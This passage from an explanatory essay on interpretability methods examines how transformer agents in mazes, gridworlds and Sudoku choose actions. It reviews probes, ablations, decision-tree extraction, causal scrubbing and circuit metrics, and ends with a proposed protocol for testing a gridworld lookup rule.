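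This is useful because memory tokens cannot read later ones, so memories formed on the way down to the first reward cannot record that the path leads there. The reward is at the end of a branch, so the walk must climb back up to leave it. The network can mark the steps of that climb as part of the path, and their inverse actions give the way down.

Fang and Rajan restricted the query token's attention in the last layer to find out what the network reads when it chooses an action. Its output was unaffected when the token could read only memories that involved the current place, or only those of them that lay on the path to the reward, whichever direction the walk had been going. Its predictions became worse when the token could read only memories of the current place that were off the path.

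This is a table that the agent builds in its context. The current place selects the row, attention retrieves it, and the entry contains a mark and a direction. If no memory has the mark, the agent goes to the parent. The intervention is good evidence that the last layer needs only these memories. The evidence for what the memories contain is weaker because it comes from probes. A direct test would be to change "left" to "right" inside a marked memory and check whether the agent changes direction.

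### A calculation in the grid

Fang and Rajan infer that the network trained on grids instead compares the current square's position with the reward's in its second layer, then picks an action in the resulting direction. Probes of the query token could recover the current square's coordinates and the direction to the reward by that layer. In the second layer, blocking the query's attention to memories near the current square or the reward hurt performance, but similar changes in the first and third layers had little effect.

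The agent's shortcuts support this account. After a context that contained only a roundabout route, it took the shortest path in over 60% of simulations, compared with 2% by chance, even though that path crossed squares it had not seen. A table of remembered squares would have no entry for these, but the network could calculate a direction for any square whose position it can estimate. The ten numbers for neighbouring squares are correlated, which may help the network place a new square among the known ones.

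The memory tokens in the grid also contain coordinates and directions to the reward. But the agent did just as well from squares it had visited only before the first reward. The memories of those squares could not contain the direction to a reward that came later, so the agent must be able to compute that direction at the query token.

### Values and routes

Fang and Rajan argue that their networks fit neither of the two usual groups of reinforcement-learning methods, model-free and model-based. Model-free methods learn values, which estimate the future reward from each place. Model-based methods use knowledge of how places connect to plan a route.

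They used linear probes to test whether the network represents values. A place d steps from the only reward has value γᵈ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In the grid, probes predicted this value well, but they did better when d was the straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. The apparent value may therefore be a by-product of the network's map. In the tree, probes worked well at γ = 0.4, where the value six steps away is 0.004, too small to be of much use. At γ = 0.8, where the value six steps away is 0.26, the probes explained at most 53% of the variance.

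To test for route planning, Fang and Rajan blocked the query's attention to memories of places between the agent and the reward. This did not affect the agent's choices. They also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Memories near the agent or the reward had high scores, while those in between had scores at or near zero.

These results are convincing evidence that the query token does not trace a route when the agent chooses an action. They are weaker evidence against planning in general, because the memory tokens could have planned the route earlier. In Fang and Rajan's account of the tree maze, the network links steps backwards from the reward to the root, which resembles planning a route in advance. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a similar backward search in a network that finds paths through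 trees from a list of their connections.

Integrated gradients could have missed this earlier processing. The method compares the real input with a baseline, and Fang and Rajan's baseline removed only the actions from the memories, so only the actions could receive credit. If the network links two steps because one ends where the other begins, the link depends on the places rather than the actions, and the score would be zero.

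### What a transformer can do and what training produces

A transformer can implement a standard model-free method in its context. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved this by choosing the weights by hand. One of the methods they implemented is SARSA, which estimates the value of taking an action in a state as w·φ, where φ is a list of features and w a list of adjustable numbers. After n steps, it changes w to

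w + (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ, where δᵢ = rᵢ₊₁ + γw·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ.

Here α is the step size and δᵢ is the temporal-difference error. If each state-action pair has its own feature, w is a table of values stored in the input instead of the transformer's weights.

The construction needs one attention head without a softmax. Each step of experience is a token containing φᵢ, γφᵢ₊₁ and rᵢ₊₁, and a final token contains w. Liang and Lai chose the query and key weights so that the attention score between the final token and step i is δᵢ. The value weights output αφᵢ. Averaging the products αδᵢφᵢ over the steps and adding the result to w gives the SARSA update.

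Their training result is much narrower. They trained the transformer to copy precomputed SARSA updates and proved that it reaches the right weights if it starts close enough to them. In experiments, it also learned those weights from small random values, though with some parts set to zero beforehand. A single head with softmax did not match the SARSA updates, which makes sense because δᵢ can be negative and softmax weights cannot.

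Fang and Rajan trained their networks on correct actions, with no algorithm to copy, and found no sign of useful values in the tree maze. Networks trained this way can also depart from theory, which predicts that under ideal conditions they should choose actions by a form of Bayesian reasoning. The order of past results should then make no difference if the rewards come from fixed distributions. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained networks on simple choices between actions with uncertain rewards. Reordering the context, and other changes that should have made no difference, altered the networks' action probabilities, even when their performance closely tracked that of the Bayesian method.

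## Tests of whether a rule is really used and where it sits

Chen, Du and colleagues reordered an agent's past results and observed its actions, which required no access to the network's internals. Tests like this can refute a lookup rule, but they cannot show which part of the network produces the behaviour. Finding that part requires interventions on internal activations, and their results are easier to misinterpret.

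### Testing the behaviour

The most thorough behavioural test is to run the policy on every state. Suppose a gridworld room has 36 squares inside its walls, with a goal in one corner and four identical obstacles. The agent can stand on 35 squares and face four directions, and the obstacles can occupy any four of the other 34 squares. That makes about 6.5 million states, few enough to run through a one-layer model. The experimenter can then group the states by their cell in the claimed table and look for cells where the preferred action varies.

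In larger environments, researchers can change one feature at a time and check whether the action changes only when the rule predicts it. This test can miss a feature that has a substitute. If an agent stops for either of two cues, it will still stop when only one is removed.

Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to individual neurons, and the same technique works for a policy's actions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for this. VIPER runs the trained policy, records the states the policy visits and the actions it prefers, and fits a tree to them. VIPER then lets the tree act and records the states the tree reaches, again with the trained policy's preferred actions. It fits a new tree to all the records so far and repeats, keeping the best tree at the end. Letting the tree act is useful because its mistakes lead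 to states that the trained policy would seldom visit.

VIPER does not treat all states equally. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight of a state s as

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the state under the trained policy, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there, and the minimum is over all actions. A state therefore counts for more if a bad choice would be costly. PPO does not learn Q, so for policies of that kind VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If V is then the value of the most probable action, the weight is the logit difference between the most and least probable actions. A state with action probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a weight of 4.6, about 16 times that of a state with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. This measures the policy's confidence rather than the cost of a mistake. It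 also means that an experimenter who wants to know how often the tree and the policy agree should measure this on unweighted states.

A decision tree with five leaves can reproduce Bloom's nine cells in *Dynamic Obstacles*: one leaf for walls, and two each for obstacles and the goal, where the action depends on the RTG. A much larger tree would not prove that the policy lacks a short rule, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Large trees also explain less. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always list the conditions behind a single action but cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

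Trees can also give a first indication of where a behaviour sits. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fitted a tree to each neuron in a layer of small control policies and treated every path through a tree as a candidate behaviour. On classical control tasks, ordinary fully connected networks scored 0.94 out of 1 for modularity, which is high when each neuron carries information about only one behaviour. But they scored only 0.30 on a measure of how much more information the most informative neuron carries about a behaviour than the second most informative. Both results could hold if several specialised neurons share the same behaviour, which would then be hard to remove by ablating any one of them.

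### A goal that is always in the corner

Even if a rule matches an agent's actions in every state it visits, that may not show which rule the agent uses. In Bloom's room, the goal is always green and in the same corner. If an agent with a high RTG walks into the goal every time, it could be responding to any of the three features below.

| Object ahead | Is it a goal? | Is it green? | Is it a goal with a wall behind it? |
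|---|---|---|---|
| Green goal in the corner | yes | yes | yes |
| Green goal in open floor | yes | yes | no |
| Red goal in the corner | yes | no | yes |
| Green ball in open floor | no | yes | no |

Only the first row occurs in the room, so the three features agree in every recorded state, and a table based on any one of them fits equally well. More steps in the same room would not distinguish the features, and VIPER would choose among them arbitrarily. The states in the other rows do distinguish them, but the experimenter has to create those states.

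Testing a rule on new states also creates problems. In a model with one-hot inputs, training can only shrink the vector for a colour that never appears in the training data, so painting the goal red would test the absence of green more than the presence of red. If the agent ignores a goal on open floor, then "goal ahead" is not the feature the network uses, but the rule still predicts everything the agent does in its original room.

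### Needed, sufficient and specific

Claims about location usually combine three properties. A component is needed if removing it disrupts the behaviour, sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with the other components disabled, and specific if removing it leaves other behaviours alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula for each:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ normal performance),
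sufficiency = performance with only the component ÷ normal performance,
specificity = |effect on the target| ÷ Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|,

where the sum includes the target. The invented numbers below show how often an agent behaves correctly before and after the removal of one of two heads.

| Behaviour | Intact | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles | 98% | 20% | 22% |
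| Avoids walls | 99% | 31% | 97% |
| Enters the goal | 97% | 25% | 95% |

Heads A and B have necessity scores of 0.80 and 0.78 for avoiding obstacles, so an experimenter who tested only that behaviour would consider them equally important. Their specificity scores are 0.36 for head A and 0.95 for head B. A component that damaged all three behaviours equally would score 0.33, so head A is hardly specific to avoiding obstacles. It might do something general, such as passing on the RTG.

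A head's specificity score is meaningless unless the head is also necessary. A head whose removal lowers obstacle avoidance by only 0.4 points and changes nothing else still gets a perfect score of 1. The percentages also need a baseline, since an agent choosing at random among three actions would avoid obstacles two thirds of the time. Without head A, the agent avoids them only 20% of the time, so it has lost its obstacle rule and something else is also pushing it forward.

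Real networks often resemble head A. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the most important attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the components identified for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. With a second method of choosing components, the average difference was 5.4 points.

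Sets of individual MLP neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Under the first method, typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for whole components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP layers. This overlap should be even greater in a gridworld model with a single MLP layer, because almost everything the agent does passes through that layer. A claim that a rule is in the MLP therefore has to name neurons.

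Sufficiency tests usually test a set of components together, and a set that passes may include components that aren't needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections in two published circuits had little effect on how well the circuits approximated the full model.

### How ablation misleads

Removing a component can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a head outputs 5 for an obstacle and 4 otherwise, only the difference of 1 carries information about the obstacle. Setting the output to zero removes both that difference and the constant 4, which later layers may rely on.

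Replacing a head's output with its average preserves the constant part of the output, but the average can still be a value the head never produces. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the starting object is a key and −1 when it is a ball, and a later neuron computes max(0, x − 0.5). If keys and balls are equally common, the average is 0, which leaves the neuron inactive, just as a ball would. The agent then fails only when the object is a key. An experimenter might conclude that the head handles only keys, although it distinguishes keys from balls.

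Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead recommends replacing the output with one from a randomly chosen input. In the example, half of the episodes of each kind would then get the wrong signal, which correctly shows that the head matters for both kinds. The head does produce each substituted output on some input, though that output may still be unusual in combination with the network's other activations.

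Later layers complicate all these methods because they can amplify the effect of an ablation, as the MLP did in Bloom's obstacle model, or hide it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites backup heads found in a language model, which take over when an experimenter removes the heads that normally perform the task. Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablation studies tend to assume that components act independently, and that this assumption often fails.

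Duplicate heads can make single-head tests misleading even when nothing adapts to the removal. Suppose the observation contributes +2 to forward-minus-right and two heads contribute −3 each. The total is −4, so the agent turns right. Removing either head alone leaves −1, and the agent still turns right, so both heads look unimportant. Removing both leaves +2, and the agent walks forward. Testing both heads together takes little extra work in a two-head model, but MemoryDT has 24 heads, which make 276 pairs and almost 17 million possible sets.

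### Specialised heads in a Sudoku model

One of the best-controlled tests of location comes from a transformer that solves Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer on the steps of a solving program, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Like OthelloGPT, it learned from recorded moves rather than rewards. Each move places a digit in a cell, and the digit must not already appear in that cell's row, column or 3-by-3 box.

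Some heads seem to enforce this restriction in one part of the grid. Head 6 in layer 4 (L4H6) attends mostly to columns 4 to 6. It lowers the logits for placing a digit in one of those columns if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is missing. This is close to a localized lookup rule, because the head's effect on the logits for a given digit and column depends on one yes-or-no fact.

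Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. They measured how the logits of illegal placements changed in each head's own region and in a control region of the same type.

| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
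| L6H3 | central box | +0.937 | −0.108 |

The control region shows that the ablation did not raise every logit equally. For L4H6, the gap between the two regions is 1.596, so the ablation multiplied the probability of illegal placements in columns 4 to 6, relative to those in the control region, by about five. The heads are specific to their regions, at least compared with one control each. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report how often the model then made an illegal placement, so the result shows that a head contributes to the rule but not that the model needs that head to obey it. They also chose these three heads as examples of specialisation, so the other 61 may be less clearly specialised.

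Specialisation is even clearer in the last MLP layer, where 91 neurons detect that a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each of the 81 cells has at least one such neuron. An active neuron promotes all nine digits for its cell about equally. This is enough because the earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons in 1,000 positions with two such cells by ablating the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. The other cell is an especially good control because both measurements came from the same board and the same run, so general damage to the network cannot explain the difference. However, the evidence comes from a single trained model.

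### Several sets of heads that each suffice

Language models look less orderly. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each attention head in four Llama 3 models by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They kept the models' weights fixed and fitted the gates twice to preserve performance on a task, first with a slight pressure towards 1 and then towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high both times, interferes if its gate stays low both times, and is irrelevant if its gate is high the first time and low the second.

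Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. On syntax problems, no more than 1.5% of the heads in any model helped in all ten fits, but 68–73% helped in at least one. For mathematics, the figures were 18–38% and 74–81%. The fits had found different sets of heads, each set able to do the task. The researchers concluded that heads have low modularity, meaning that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

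This is compatible with the Sudoku result. Kniazev and Fijalkow removed one head and left the others unchanged, while Nam and colleagues adjusted all the heads at once, which could find combinations that the intact model may never use. Nam and colleagues' tasks were also much broader than checking a column for a digit. A two-head gridworld model has only three possible sets of heads, which leaves little room for alternative combinations, but MemoryDT has plenty of room for them.

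Some abilities can still be separated when modularity is low. Nam and colleagues also fitted gates to preserve a model's ability to work out a task from examples while removing its ability to follow written instructions. They tested the gates on turning singular words into plurals, a task they had left out of the fitting. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with instructions. The reverse separation was less clean, as gates that removed the use of examples also cut accuracy with instructions to 21%.

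### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an entire explanation at once, rather than one component at a time as ablation does. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis about which components matter and which input feature each one depends on. The algorithm then randomises everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the network still works.

Suppose the hypothesis is that when an agent has a high RTG and an obstacle ahead, head 1 stops it from moving forward using only those two facts, and head 0 is irrelevant. For one such state, the test runs head 1 on a different state that also has a high RTG and an obstacle ahead, and runs head 0 on a state chosen at random. If the hypothesis also holds that nothing else in view matters to the direct path from the observation, that path gets its input from another state with an obstacle ahead. The MLP and output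 layer then compute the action from these mixed inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should still turn.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two parts of the explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance when tested separately, and the whole explanation preserved 72%, where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with shuffled answers. More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more replacements. In a second model, which continues repeated sequences, a simple explanation preserved only 35%, and several additions raised this to 86%.

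The method can fail to reject a wrong hypothesis. It cannot distinguish between features that always occur together, so in Bloom's room it would accept "goal ahead" and "green tile ahead" equally. It can also overestimate a mechanism's effect if the hypothesis leaves out another component that normally counteracts it.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model. Another commenter in the same discussion reported that explanations of toy models of modular arithmetic had held up quite well under such tests. A one-layer gridworld policy is much closer to those toy models, so the method's poor record on language models is a weak reason to avoid it here.

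### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the same function that determines the correct turn from the starting object and the layout in MemoryDT's task. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

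One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When it interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, it found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. A neuron can have more than one interpretation, depending on which outputs count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It computes OR if outputs above 0.3 count as true, and AND if only outputs above 0.7 do.

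Searching the network for a candidate algorithm did not identify a single one. Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and found 159 places where the network's activations perfectly matched one of them under intervention, with matches for both algorithms. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

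The totals are high partly because two circuits that differ by one dispensable connection count separately, and because a circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers, even if its output values differ from those of the full network. The number of interpretations fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to about four. A gridworld policy may have fewer interpretations for a similar reason, since it has to handle walls, obstacles and goals with the same few components.

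Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations can serve equally well for predicting or controlling behaviour, but finding out what the network really computes requires stricter criteria, such as accounting for every internal state and justifying each omitted component. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out.

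The networks were far simpler than transformers, but the problem also appears in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable, so alternatives may differ in more than their wiring.

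For a lookup rule, this problem affects claims about where the rule sits much more than claims about what the table contains. Anyone can check the table's entries against the model's behaviour. The claim that head 1 implements the obstacle row may be one of several descriptions that pass the same tests, so it needs to be compared with specific alternatives.

### When the method changes the score

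Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a circuit's score depends on how researchers test it. They listed six choices in designing an ablation, including what value to substitute, whether to replace a component's whole output or only one connection, and whether to disable the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

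The main example was a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score was the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that remained when everything outside the circuit was ablated. The original study reported 87%, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below zero.

A circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Small denominators can make individual scores enormous, and Miller and colleagues found prompts that scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also vary with the sample of prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit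 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), resampling 200 test prompts typically moved a circuit's score by 5.6 points.

Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. When the test and the reference answer used the same kind of ablation, all three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

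Li and Subramani got the same overall results with zero and mean ablation, and with two methods of choosing components. However, the two methods chose largely different components for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. One method's selections for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Broad conclusions about a network may therefore be more reliable than a list of its important components.

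### A protocol for a gridworld rule

Suppose someone claims that an agent chooses its action from the RTG and the object ahead, and that a single head makes it turn away from obstacles when the RTG is 0 or higher. Bloom's original model allows only a partial test of this claim, because its goal never moved. For a better test, an experimenter would train ten new models with one-hot inputs, each from a different random seed, in rooms where the goal's position and the objects' colours vary. They would hold out some layouts, including some with the goal in open floor, and write down the full lookup table before looking at the held-out layouts.

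The experimenter tests the head by patching its output in both directions between two states with the same return-to-go (RTG), one with empty floor ahead and the other with an obstacle. The preferred action should reverse each time. As a matched control, the experimenter copies the head's output from one obstacle state to another, which disturbs the head in a similar way but should not change the action. The experimenter should repeat these tests on the other heads, individually and together.

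Head numbering is arbitrary, so the obstacle head may be head 0 in one model and head 1 in another. Picking the head with the largest effect and testing it on the same states would exaggerate the result, so the experimenter can use half of the states to choose the head and the other half to test it.

The thresholds below are arbitrary, as in most tests of this kind, but fixing them beforehand means the claim can fail.

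| Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|
| Held-out layouts | The action matches the table in less than 90% of states in any cell |
| Changes to tiles that the rule ignores | The preferred action changes in more than 5% of states |
| Head output copied from empty floor to obstacle | Less than half of the actions change to "forward" |
| Matched control, and the same copying with other heads | Any of these has more than a quarter of the main effect |
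| Head ablated in wall and goal states | Correct behaviour falls by more than a quarter as much as it does with obstacles |
| Ten training seeds | Fewer than eight models pass all the other tests |

Ten seeds are still a small sample. If all ten models passed, the true pass rate for this training method could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

A model that passes the first two tests but fails the ones involving the head follows the table without storing the obstacle rule in one place. A model that fails only when the goal is on open floor probably uses a narrower feature than "goal ahead". If most models pass but depend on different components, the task and training produce the table, and its location varies by chance between runs.
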